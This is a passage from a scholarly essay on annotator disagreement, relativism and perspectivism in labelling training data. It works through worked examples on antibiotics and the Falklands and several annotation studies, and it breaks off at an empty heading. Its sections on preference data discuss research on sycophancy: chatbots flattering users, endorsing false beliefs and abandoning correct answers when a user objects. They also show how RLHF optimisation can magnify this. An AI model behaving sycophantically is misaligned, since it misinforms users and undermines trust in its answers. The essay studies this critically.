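Some critics try to dismiss relativism more quickly by arguing that nobody can state it without contradiction. The argument goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates examines the sophist Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things and asks whether everyone is as good a measure in astronomy as an expert. Most people think Protagoras is wrong, and if every opinion is true, theirs is too, which makes his doctrine false. In Jowett's translation, one of the speakers says that Protagoras is "caught when he ascribes truth to the opinions of others" who contradict him.

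The usual objection to Plato's argument against Protagoras is that it drops a qualification. Protagoras need only admit that his doctrine is false for the people who reject it. MacFarlane thinks Plato was probably targeting a cruder view, on which whatever appears to anyone is true without qualification, and the argument does refute that view.

Modern versions of the self-refutation argument target global relativism, the thesis that nothing is true except relative to a standpoint. If the thesis is true for everyone, at least one truth isn't relative, and the thesis is false. If it is true only for some people, there is no contradiction, but critics say the relativist can't assert it, because asserting something means presenting it as true for everyone. MacFarlane sees no reason for a relativist to accept that description of assertion.

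Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) makes a subtler argument. His relativist cannot say that there were dinosaurs, only that according to a theory we accept there were dinosaurs. It would be odd if there were absolute facts about what theories imply but about nothing else, so the relativist has to add that, according to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept according to which there were dinosaurs, and so on without end. Nobody can mean an infinitely long claim. MacFarlane replies that this misplaces the relativity. A relativist who says that there were dinosaurs is making a claim about dinosaurs, and "for me" describes how she puts it forward, not part of what she claims. *Paradox and Relativism* also argues that a radical global relativism can survive both lines of attack, but does not try to show that it is plausible.

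Relativism about a single domain, such as taste, avoids self-refutation more easily. The thesis that claims of taste are true only relative to a standard is not itself a claim of taste, so its defenders can assert it as plainly true. MacFarlane warns that they still have to explain what it is to assert something one takes to be only relatively true, and much of his book tries to explain this.

The charge that relativism refutes itself is not the best objection to relativism about labels. A perspectivist could consistently be a relativist about jokes, but that would not show that two conflicting labels about antibiotics can both be correct. MacFarlane believes in an objective world that science can discover, and he offers relative truth for talk that is not fully objective.

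Another of Plato's arguments, which Keeling (2020) calls the Future Argument in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, bears more directly on the medical reply. Even if each of us is the measure of how things seem now, some people predict the future better than others. Plato's example is a layman who expects to come down with a fever and a doctor who expects that he won't. They can't both be right, and the patient will find out which of them was. Much of what the annotators have to judge about the symptom is also a prediction.

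### Fact and value, objective and subjective, agreed and disputed

People arguing about labels often confuse three distinctions: whether a judgment describes something or evaluates it (fact versus value), whether its correctness depends on someone's responses or standards (subjective versus objective), and whether people in fact agree about it. The fact that a question is disputed or calls for a value judgment doesn't show that it is subjective, or that every answer to it is valid.

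Whether a claim is factual, whether its truth depends on people's responses, and whether people agree on it are separate questions. The antibiotics claim is factual and objective, yet people dispute it. "This joke offends me" is also factual, and a liar could say it falsely, but its truth depends entirely on the speaker's response. Almost everyone agrees that rotten eggs smell disgusting, but this is true only because of how people respond to the smell. Almost everyone also agrees that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, which is as clear a value judgment as any. People disagreed about slavery for centuries, yet few today would say that the slaveholders' opinion was correct for slaveholders.

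The word "subjective" is ambiguous. MacFarlane observes that many philosophers think redness can't be defined without mentioning human vision. He still counts "red" as objective, because the quirks of one person's eyesight don't change what is red. Similarly, a judgment can depend on how people in general respond without depending on how each annotator responds.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* introduces "monophonic" items as those on which annotators are unanimous, then describes them as having a single valid answer. This confuses agreement with objectivity, since five annotators can share a mistake, and the antibiotics item has a single valid answer however they vote. Researchers also can't sort items by looking for words such as "tasty" or "offensive" if Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, is right that faultless disagreement doesn't require a special kind of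 predicate.

### Do value judgments have correct answers?

Moral realists hold that some moral judgments are true whether or not anyone accepts them. If they are right, one of two annotators who disagree about whether it is wrong to mock a religious group may be mistaken, just as one of two who disagree about antibiotics may be. Calling the item a value judgment would then describe its subject but not show that every label on it is valid.

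Moral realism fits the way people treat their moral views. They argue for them, give them up for reasons, and afterwards think they were mistaken, not that their tastes have changed. Opponents of realism point to disagreements that persist among informed and careful people, with no decisive test to settle them. According to Cohnitz and Marques in *Disagreements*, some philosophers infer that if disagreements on a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it.

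Realists can resist this by understanding faultlessness epistemically, so that people can disagree blamelessly about a question that has an answer. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realism can accommodate such disagreements in this way, and Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, makes a similar case even for taste. This seems a good defence of realism, but it doesn't support the claim that both labels are correct, since a label can be wrong even if the person who gave it isn't to blame. It also leaves open how a researcher would find out which label is wrong, and that is the opponents' better point.

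The alternatives to realism do not make every sincere label correct either. A. J. Ayer's expressivism holds that a moral judgment expresses an attitude and describes nothing, so conflicting moral labels are neither correct nor incorrect, though a researcher could keep them as a record of attitudes. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, want moral claims to obey ordinary logic, so that people can contradict each other about them. Kölbel shows that the proof then works without mentioning truth, because such an expressivist will presumably accept that if cruelty is not permissible, it is a mistake to judge that it is. A moral relativist can also fault a label, for instance when an annotator with a settled objection to mockery misreads a mocking joke as affectionate and approves it.

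Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the distinction between fact and value to argue against relying on people's existing judgments. What people choose or believe is a fact about them, and it can't settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. This objection applies to a soft label as much as to a majority vote if either is treated as the authority on a moral question.

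Gabriel thinks developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral theory. Fairness might be a better reason than truth for keeping divided labels on the joke, because an official answer would impose one group's view on the others while the question is still open. That reason doesn't apply to the antibiotics question, because the answer is a settled biological fact and a patient who acts on the wrong answer takes a drug that won't help.

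## What happens when factual mistakes are kept as perspectives?

A model trained on soft labels learns a mistake in proportion to how many annotators made it. Suppose that ten annotators, not five, judge the statement that antibiotics cure the common cold, and that seven correctly label it false. The soft label is 0.7 for "false" and 0.3 for "true". If q is the probability that the model assigns to "false", the cross-entropy is

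−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

If q is the probability the model gives to the statement being false, the slope of the loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q). This is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is about 0.61. A model that is 99% sure the statement is false has a loss of about 1.39, so further training on this item would make it less sure of something true. A test that used the same measure would rank it below a model that gives the truth a probability of only 0.7. One such item among thousands would do little harm, but a common misconception affects the labels on every item that involves it.

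### The gap in reward

Preference data can contain the same mistake. Suppose the ten annotators choose between two equally well-written replies to a question about a cold, a true one that advises against antibiotics and a false one that recommends them. Let d be the reward model's score for the true reply minus its score for the false one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting value of d is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who chose the true reply.

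| Annotators who chose the true reply | Best-fitting reward gap | Winner by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | ln 9 = 2.20 | True reply |
| 7 of 10 | ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 | True reply |
| 3 of 10 | ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 | False reply |
| 1 of 10 | ln(1/9) = −2.20 | False reply |

The difference between 0.85 and 2.20 matters because a reward model also scores qualities other than truth. If a friendly tone adds one point, a friendly reply in favour of antibiotics outscores a curt but true one when the gap is 0.85, but not when it is 2.20.

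Developers next train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model they started with. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step, in which the chatbot's new probability for a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. The odds of the true reply over the false one are therefore multiplied by e^(βd), where d is the true reply's score minus the false reply's score.

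If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, a gap of 0.85 with β = 1 leads it to give the true reply 70% of the time, the same rate as the annotators. With β = 3, it gives the true reply 93% of the time if the gap is 0.85, but only 7% of the time if the gap is −0.85. Hard optimisation turns a modest majority into near certainty, whether or not the majority is right. The chatbot's reply then depends mostly on whether the gap is positive or negative, and the minority votes that a perspectivist took care to keep have little effect on it.

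A chatbot that already answers correctly almost every time is safer. If it initially gives the false reply one time in a thousand, the same push toward that reply raises the rate to about 13 in a thousand.

### When most annotators are wrong

If seven of the ten annotators hold the false belief about antibiotics, the soft label gives the true answer a probability of 0.3, and the reward gap is −0.85. A majority vote also favors the false answer and would make it the gold label, so training would push the model's probability for the true answer towards zero. The relativism argument concludes that researchers should find the correct label and train on that alone, but they can't be sure of finding it by counting votes.

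Hiring more annotators makes the majority vote more accurate only if each one is more likely to be right than wrong, as Condorcet showed in 1785. If annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, those figures fall to 16% and 2%. Real annotators often get false beliefs from the same sources, so their votes aren't independent.

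On items that split seven to three, a researcher who can't check the answers risks making a model underconfident in correct answers with a soft label or, more seriously, overconfident in wrong ones with a majority vote. Suppose the vote leads to a model that is 99% sure of the majority's answer, and the soft label to one that is 70% sure. If the models are scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer, the soft-label model does better on average when the majority is wrong on more than about 9% of these items. A soft label can therefore be the better choice even for facts with one correct answer, if the only alternative is a majority vote.

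An external check resolves the dilemma for the antibiotics item. Clinical trials can compare antibiotics with a placebo, and once researchers know the result, they can label the statement false with probability 1, regardless of how the ten annotators voted.

### How well annotators spot errors

The seven-to-three split is invented, but a real experiment came fairly close to it. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 100 pairs of replies to factual questions. They inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one reply of each pair. For example, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one reply and nine in the other.

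Three annotators without special expertise compared the replies. On average, they called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate reply in 77% of the rest, so almost a fifth of all their judgments favoured the reply with the planted errors. A reward model fitted to the choices that weren't ties would score the more accurate reply about 1.2 higher.

These judgments are hard to see as perspectives. The number of storeys in the tower doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, and the annotators who chose the reply that said nine probably missed the number or didn't check it. A few may have noticed the error but preferred the rest of the reply, though nobody can tell that from the choice alone.

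Findeis and colleagues also tested an external check, using AI models in place of human annotators. Their system splits each reply into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and gives the results to a model that makes the final choice. This raised the model's agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with a more elaborate one, so better instructions alone could have produced much of the first gain. A web search is also a weaker check than a measurement, since the model still has to judge what it finds.

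Their work on mathematics gives a cleaner example. They checked a set of 116 hard school problems against errors others had reported and found that two of the official answers were wrong. They then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no more errors. On those two problems, the versions of their system that could run calculations had consistently chosen the correct answer.

However, checking facts can only settle factual questions. On some test prompts that called for a refusal, the system compared the facts in the two replies and chose the more accurate one over the refusal.

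### Replies that agree with the user

An annotator may also prefer a false reply because it agrees with the user. Many researchers blame preference labels for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and endorse their beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. An annotator may know that the user is mistaken and still prefer the kinder reply, or may share the user's misconception and choose the reply that matches it. They call the second "self-agreement", and the antibiotics item is an example. They conjecture that it is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies.

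Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models have picked up such a bias by adding a user's wrong guess to a set of factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates made the selected reply more likely to endorse the error on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

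Their analysis also gives a reason to keep every vote. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, the average reward gap depends on the size of each majority as well as its direction. Suppose annotators prefer the endorsing reply by 55% to 45% on nine pairs, and the correcting reply by 90% to 10% on a tenth. The nine small majorities contribute 0.20 each, or 1.81 in all, and the large one contributes −2.20, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction. A majority vote on each pair would record nine wins for endorsement and one for correction. If annotators reject a blatant error almost unanimously but are nearly indifferent elsewhere, a dataset that keeps only the winners loses the information that would have made the average reward higher for correction.

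In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias in the preference data themselves. They used an AI model to judge whether each user's claims were valid and how far each reply agreed with them. In the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points respectively. The margin was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

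Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, and the margin was often largest in those cases. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. This weakens the usual explanation that annotators simply like being agreed with. A result from American annotators in Community Alignment fits that explanation better, with a margin of 10.1 points for false factual claims and only 3.4 for true ones. But the 10.1-point figure comes from 375 comparisons, which represent only about 125 choices because each choice among four replies yields three comparisons. The grading is also uncertain because the three AI graders often disagreed about which reply in a pair was more agreeable, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41, although they all found margins in the same direction in every dataset.

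Kindness may explain part of the preference for agreeable replies. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies offered more emotional support and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference labels are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy. The developers of these models publish a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example replies. By the end of that earlier stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons,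 by 4.2 points on average.

The measure closest to factual error was how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objected. Preference training lowered this rate from 53.4% to 48.0% in one model and from 50.9% to 45.1% in another, and raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% in the third. The models were small, however, and other AI models had written many of the example replies. Those other models had been through preference training, so annotators' preferences may have influenced the results through those replies.

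It seems fair to say that annotators reward some false replies and that optimisation can magnify the effect, but not that preference labels are the main source of sycophancy. Sycophancy is also a weak argument against perspectivism in particular. Each record in Chatbot Arena is a single user's choice, so there is no disagreement to preserve. The problem is using approval as a measure of truth, and Kazeev and Phan object to this when they ask developers to check accuracy against reality.

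### Keeping a record of belief

A perspectivist can accept all of this and still want to keep the three mistaken labels on the antibiotics item as a record of what people think. A health agency planning a campaign would want to know how common the misconception is, and changing the labels to match the biology would falsify that record.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a type of model suited to this purpose, a "distributionally pluralistic" model, which gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. They recommend it for work such as simulating a population or trying out a survey, but warn that it will also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. For chatbots that give advice, they instead propose presenting all the reasonable answers, but only when a question has no established correct one.

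This sounds like the right division, but their definition of a correct answer is too broad. They count an answer as correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. By the second test, a falsehood that nearly everyone believed would count as correct. Only the first test should apply to the antibiotics item.

The perspectivist reply works if researchers separate labels for what annotators believe from labels for what is true. A dataset could put these in two columns, and a model could use the belief column only to learn how to answer questions about people's beliefs. Preference data usually lack these columns and record only which reply each annotator chose.

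Kazeev and Phan discuss a partial remedy: asking people what they would prefer if their belief turned out to be false. Someone who wants to get rid of a cold would presumably not want a drug that does nothing. Choosing such a drug by mistake therefore conflicts with the annotator's own goal, which is a reason not to count the choice among the annotator's values. But the remedy requires annotators to set aside a belief they may not know is in doubt, and researchers still can't tell from the answers whether the belief is false.

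Even if a dataset labels belief and truth separately, a model trained on it may still confuse "you believe this" with "this is true". According to *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, a press release about a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, language models may not reliably acknowledge that a user holds a false belief.

A chatbot can also match the distribution of beliefs exactly while misinforming everyone who is mistaken. Suppose it tells the 30% of users who believe in antibiotics that they are right, and tells the other 70% that they are right too. Its answers then split 0.3 to 0.7, like the soft label. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raise this problem for questions of value in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They are pluralists, but they argue that mirroring each user isn't pluralistic, because no user ever encounters a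 different view. They want a model to change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, and not because the user insists. Their argument is stronger for antibiotics, because the view that mistaken users never encounter is the correct one.

### Facts that depend on an authority

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu (2026) point out that some factual questions have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises. Critics of perspectivism can overlook this and assume that every factual question has a single answer to train on. Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested four language models on them. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting them reason before they answered did more harm than good.

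Britain governs the Falkland Islands, and Argentina claims them. If annotators have to name the country that the islands belong to, some will answer "Britain" and others "Argentina", and both groups may know the facts. But the question combines several others. The questions of who governs the islands and which states claim them each have one answer. The question of who has the better legal claim is harder, and lawyers who disagree about it usually think the other side is wrong.

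The annotators' conflicting labels can both be correct without relativism if, as the contextualist account holds, each label is short for a statement about what some authority recognises. "Argentina regards the islands as Argentine" is true in both London and Buenos Aires, and so is "Britain regards the islands as British".

The account fits best when an authority's decision helps make the answer true. For example, a government can make a city its capital by declaring it so. But a registrar can't change the day someone was born, so if two registers give different birth dates for the same person, at least one is wrong.

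*Blind Men and the Elephant*, by Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), contains an example of this second kind. One of their sources gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. Only one can be right, and the later date may come from her baptism, the day after her birth. The test question is which birth date was *reported* for her, so both dates count as correct. All 1,094 questions concern facts on which sources disagree. The best of 32 models gave both accounts on 52% of the questions and only one on nearly all the rest. That is a poor result for recall of what sources reported, but the score shouldn't be used to measure accuracy, because a model that gave only 26 August would lose marks even though it had the date right.

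Other collections of disputed facts raise the same difficulty. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) draws on controversial Wikipedia articles, looking for places where one editor changed a word and another changed it back. It excludes edits by anonymous users to filter out vandalism, but a registered editor can still be sincerely wrong. *Preserving Historical Truth*, by contrast, describes a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries that pairs a factual account of each event with a revisionist one. This labeling plainly implies that a revisionist account doesn't become defensible just because somebody contests the factual one.

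Some apparent disputes about facts are actually about what words mean. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025) reports a small experiment in which nine language models judged 250 statements from Wikidata. On average, the models rejected about 25% of the statements, and disagreements over the meaning of a word arose on about 10%. A clearer definition would settle these disagreements without anyone having to choose between authorities.

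### Is a dispute itself a fact?

"Authorities disagree about X" seems to have one correct label. Fane and Surdeanu's benchmark depends on this, since a model fails their test if it confidently gives one answer to a disputed question. Their factual pluralism therefore has its own gold label, which is that the claim is disputed, and an annotator who denied there was a dispute over the Falklands would be wrong.

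It is hard to decide who counts as an authority. If any dissenter counts, almost everything is disputed, including whether antibiotics cure colds. If only recognised experts or governments count, someone has to decide whose recognition matters, and people may dispute that too. Researchers can avoid some of this by naming the parties. "Britain governs the islands and Argentina claims them" is true whether or not one respects either government, whereas "the islands are disputed" leaves unclear how serious the dispute is. Naming the parties also reduces the risk of false balance. A good answer about Mother Teresa's date of birth gives 26 August and mentions that some sources have the 27th, since only calling the date disputed would withhold the better-supported answer.

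A soft label can't show that two governments disagree. If six of ten annotators assign the Falklands to Britain and four to Argentina, a model trained on their labels learns to give Britain a probability of 0.6 and Argentina 0.4. Those figures would change if the researchers hired more annotators in Buenos Aires. To teach the model about the dispute, researchers need an answer that states both positions, and they can give that answer a probability of 1.

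## How can items with a correct answer be told from subjective ones?

A researcher who wants to keep the conflicting labels on the joke but correct those on the antibiotics needs a way to tell the two kinds of item apart, preferably before knowing the answers. There are at least six criteria for doing this, and the table applies each one to the four example items. The five annotators are still split three to two on every item. "Subjective" here means that someone who followed the criterion would treat both labels as correct.

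| Criterion | Joke about a religious group | "Antibiotics cure the common cold" | Reply that a symptom can wait | Answer about a poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Subjective | One correct answer | Unclear, since "safety" covers both kinds | Unclear, since "safety" covers both kinds |
| Amount of agreement | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective |
| Instructions | Whatever the designer chose | Whatever the designer chose | Whatever the designer chose | Whatever the designer chose |
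| Reasons | Subjective if both sides stand by their reasons | Subjective if the two keep their false belief | One correct answer if someone admits missing a warning sign | Subjective if both sides stand by their reasons |
| Statistics | No verdict on a single item | No verdict on a single item | No verdict on a single item | No verdict on a single item |
| External check | No check on offensiveness itself | One correct answer | One correct answer on the medical facts, no check on acceptable risk | One correct answer on the chemistry, no check on acceptable risk |

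### Kind of task

The simplest approach is to classify whole tasks, with offensiveness and humour as subjective and grammar, object recognition and fact-checking as objective. This needs no data and gives sensible results for the joke and antibiotics examples.

But annotators also disagree on tasks from the objective list, which used to include natural language inference, the task in the newspaper example. In this task, annotators judge whether one sentence, the premise, settles the truth of another, the hypothesis. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) analysed 3,113 such items with 100 labels each. In one, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Twenty-five annotators answered that the hypothesis follows, 49 answered "neither", and 26 saw a contradiction.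 The collection exaggerates how common such disagreement is, because its creators chose items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. But Choi also cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which such disagreement persisted as they added annotators.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, list similar findings for marking parts of speech and for deciding which sense of a word a writer intended. Image labels also vary. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, mention "errors" by Venezuelan annotators that arose because some Spanish words refer to slightly different sets of objects than their English translations. They conclude there is "no clear set of tasks that admit no subjectivity or disagreement".

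The evidence supports only half of that conclusion. People do disagree in every task, but that might be because they make mistakes in every task. The Venezuelan labels look correct in Spanish. In the tourist office example, "can be very helpful" might suggest that the offices aren't always helpful, which gives the 25 some support, but it is hard to see how the premise rules out a few bad offices, as the 26 thought it did.

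Whole tasks may be too large a unit for separating items with a correct answer from subjective ones. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* observes that even in a subjective task annotators will agree on some items, such as severe hate speech. Researchers could instead sort by features of the individual item, and Choi's study tests one such feature. Words like "not", "few", "most" and "only" change what follows from a sentence in ways that logicians can describe exactly, and a program can find them without looking at anyone's labels. If annotators tended to make mistakes with these words, disagreement on items containing them would probably be error. But the words explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between items, and they didn't identify the items with the most disagreement. In the 498 items for which Choi also had data on errors, the share of errors didn't differ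 detectably between hypotheses with and without such words.

This result covers only one feature of one task, and the program made mistakes (about one in nine of the hypotheses it flagged contained none of the listed words). Still, the result makes it less likely that anyone will find a simple textual feature that separates items with a correct answer from subjective ones.

### Amount of agreement

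Another option is to look at how much annotators agree. On the intersubjectivity spectrum, items with high agreement are near the objective end and items with low agreement are near the subjective end. Basile and colleagues say that an objective judgment is, in practice, one that "the vast majority of people would see and label in the same way", apart from clear errors.

This criterion classifies the antibiotics item the same way as the joke, because the annotators split the same way on both. It would do worse if all five annotators shared the misconception, because the false label would then look fully objective. It also fails on questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. Five people without a calculator may well disagree about whether 2,021 is prime, since it has no small factors, but multiplying 43 by 47 gives 2,021, so it isn't prime.

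A stricter version requires what Basile and colleagues call a qualified majority. The researcher collects labels from at least 12 annotators, keeps the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discards the item. With 12 annotators and the usual 5% threshold, at least 10 have to agree. A misconception shared by 10 of them would pass, and the researcher would discard the prime number question after a vote of eight to four. A significant majority is evidence only that the annotators weren't choosing at random. They could agree because the answer is true or because they all learned the same mistake at school.

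Basile and colleagues cite a proposal from metrology, the science of measurement, that would have helped here. It separately requires a measurement to be objective, meaning that it relates to the object, and interpersonal, meaning that different people interpret it in the same way. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos meets the second requirement, since everyone who reads the dial gets the same wrong number. Similarly, agreement between annotators is evidence that their labels are interpersonal, but it doesn't establish that the labels are right about the object.

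People who find the first two criteria unsatisfactory sometimes combine them, which is worse because the reasoning becomes circular. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers take variation in labels as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the assumption that it is subjective to decide how much of the variation is legitimate. Someone who already thinks medical safety is a matter of judgment will see the three-to-two split on the symptom as human label variation, and may then cite the split as evidence that medical safety is a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks the opposite can use the same circular reasoning to conclude that the two minority labels are errors.

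Low agreement makes it easy to find items that deserve a second look, but it can't replace that review.

### Instructions

Röttger and colleagues (2022) avoid the circularity by having the researcher decide how to treat disagreement before collecting any labels. In Fleisig and colleagues' summary, descriptive guidelines encourage annotators to give their own opinions, while prescriptive guidelines ask them to set those opinions aside and follow strict rules. Researchers using descriptive guidelines keep disagreement as information, while those using prescriptive ones treat it as a sign that the rules are incomplete or that someone misapplied them.

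Stating what a dataset's labels are meant to record helps anyone who uses it later, but it doesn't show which items are subjective. The designer can ask annotators "Does this joke offend you?" or tell them to mark every joke that contains a slur, and both instructions work for the same joke. Factual items can also be labelled descriptively, so that the labels record what annotators think. If five annotators are asked "Do you think antibiotics cure colds?" and two say yes, all five answers are correct as long as they are sincere. If the annotators are instead asked whether clinical guidance recommends antibiotics for colds, and the same two say yes, those two are wrong.

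A label that follows prescriptive guidelines is correct only by the standard of those guidelines, which can be bad. If a company tells its annotators to mark a reply as medically safe whenever it recommends seeing a doctor, they will agree almost perfectly. But they will also approve a reply that tells someone with crushing chest pain to book an appointment for next week.

Annotators don't always apply a rule as written. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, who showed people the same material under two instructions. Some judged whether certain features were present, for instance in an outfit, and others judged whether the outfit broke a dress code based on those features. Logically the answers should match, but people were less willing to say that someone had broken the rule than that the features were there. Fleisig and colleagues think annotators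 take into account consequences such as a punishment for the wearer. So some judgment gets into the labels even when the instructions are meant to exclude it, and a model trained on the factual labels would probably enforce the code more harshly than people would.

Descriptive guidelines also have a problem, because few people who invite opinions will accept every opinion. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, an annotator could reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". They complain that researchers usually leave such limits unstated, even for central concepts such as toxicity. Whoever cleans the data then sets the limits by deciding which odd labels to delete, and nobody outside the project can see or contest the decision. Fleisig and colleagues ask researchers to state the limits in advance and to document what they discard and why.

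The bird is an easier case than most safety labels. The picture is both a bird and a painting, so a form that let annotators tick two boxes would remove the disagreement. But "safe" and "unsafe" conflict, and when a form offers only those two answers, ruling one out for an item leaves one correct answer, while ruling out neither makes the item subjective. Stating the limits of acceptable disagreement is good practice, but on a yes-or-no question it can't help the researcher find out whether an item has a correct answer, because the researcher must already know that to state the limits.

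Some projects set a limit indirectly by using control items to catch careless annotators. The researchers assume these items are so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. A researcher could easily choose the statement about antibiotics as a control item. Two of the five annotators would fail it despite reading it attentively, and if the researcher then discarded all their answers, their opinions of the joke would be lost too.

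### Reasons

A label doesn't record why an annotator chose it, so a natural remedy is to ask. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this in their dataset, VariErr, to separate error from variation. Four annotators labeled 500 natural language inference items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the anonymized explained labels for each item, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments in total.

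A label counts as an error if, in the second round, nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one example, the premise says that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert the local people, and the hypothesis says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator had labeled this both "false" and "true", but the explanation for "true" had nothing to do with Jesuits. On review, all four annotators rejected that explanation, including the one who wrote it.

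| | Before review | Labels that their authors still accepted | Labels that most colleagues accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained labels | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, counted once per item | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but can handle more than two annotators and more than one label per item. The figures suggest that about 15% of the different labels were errors by the annotators' own standards, and that a good deal of disagreement remained without them. Deleting the labels that most colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement among the rest, so the rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence than the rise to 0.50. For the 0.50 figure, nobody had to give up a label merely because the others disliked it, although each annotator had seen the others'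 explanations by then.

Explanations were also a somewhat better guide to errors than votes. About 15 of 100 randomly chosen labels would be errors, compared with 42 of the 100 labels with the least support among the four annotators. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead ranked labels by how often the other annotators had accepted the explanations, 47 of the worst 100 were errors. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, found 46 after reading the explanations, and a vote by 100 crowd workers found the fewest, 35. Even with the best of these methods, removing the 100 most suspect labels would delete more good labels than bad ones.

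Authors and their colleagues don't always reject the same labels. For the label "neither", one or the other rejected 153 explanations, and in 92 of these cases the authors stood by their explanation but most of their colleagues rejected it. Weber-Genzel et al. count only the author's verdict, which protects a lone dissenter whether their argument is good or bad.

For example, an annotator who believes the statement about antibiotics might write that colds come from germs and antibiotics kill germs. The explanation will still make sense to that annotator a month later. Colleagues would reject it if they knew about viruses, but then the result depends on what most of them happen to know, so the method is a vote again. Asking for reasons works best when an annotator has overlooked something that someone else mentions in their explanation, such as a warning sign in the patient's message. It exposes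 slips and hasty readings much more reliably than sincere false beliefs.

Most datasets don't record annotators' reasons, so researchers have to infer the causes of disagreement afterwards. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences as showing that over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of these should count as pure annotation error. The first figure fits Zhang and colleagues' results for the two datasets combined.

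The second figure is less reliable. It seems to be based on how often errors in the replies contributed to the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled. But an annotator may have noticed an error and preferred the reply anyway, which would not be an annotation error. A disagreement that appears to be about length may also involve an annotator who stopped reading halfway. The true share of annotation error could therefore be lower or higher than a quarter, and nobody can determine it from the annotators' choices alone.

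In a pair that Xu and colleagues reproduce from MultiPref, a user asks whether a language model would need a body in order to be sentient. One reply answers no, the other calls it an open question, and the two annotators prefer different replies. Xu and colleagues present this as a legitimate difference in preference about content, and it may be. But whether experts have settled the question is a factual matter, and if they haven't, the annotator who chose the flat "no" may have rewarded false certainty. A one-sentence explanation from this annotator would have shown whether they believed the "no" or just liked a direct answer.

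### Statistics

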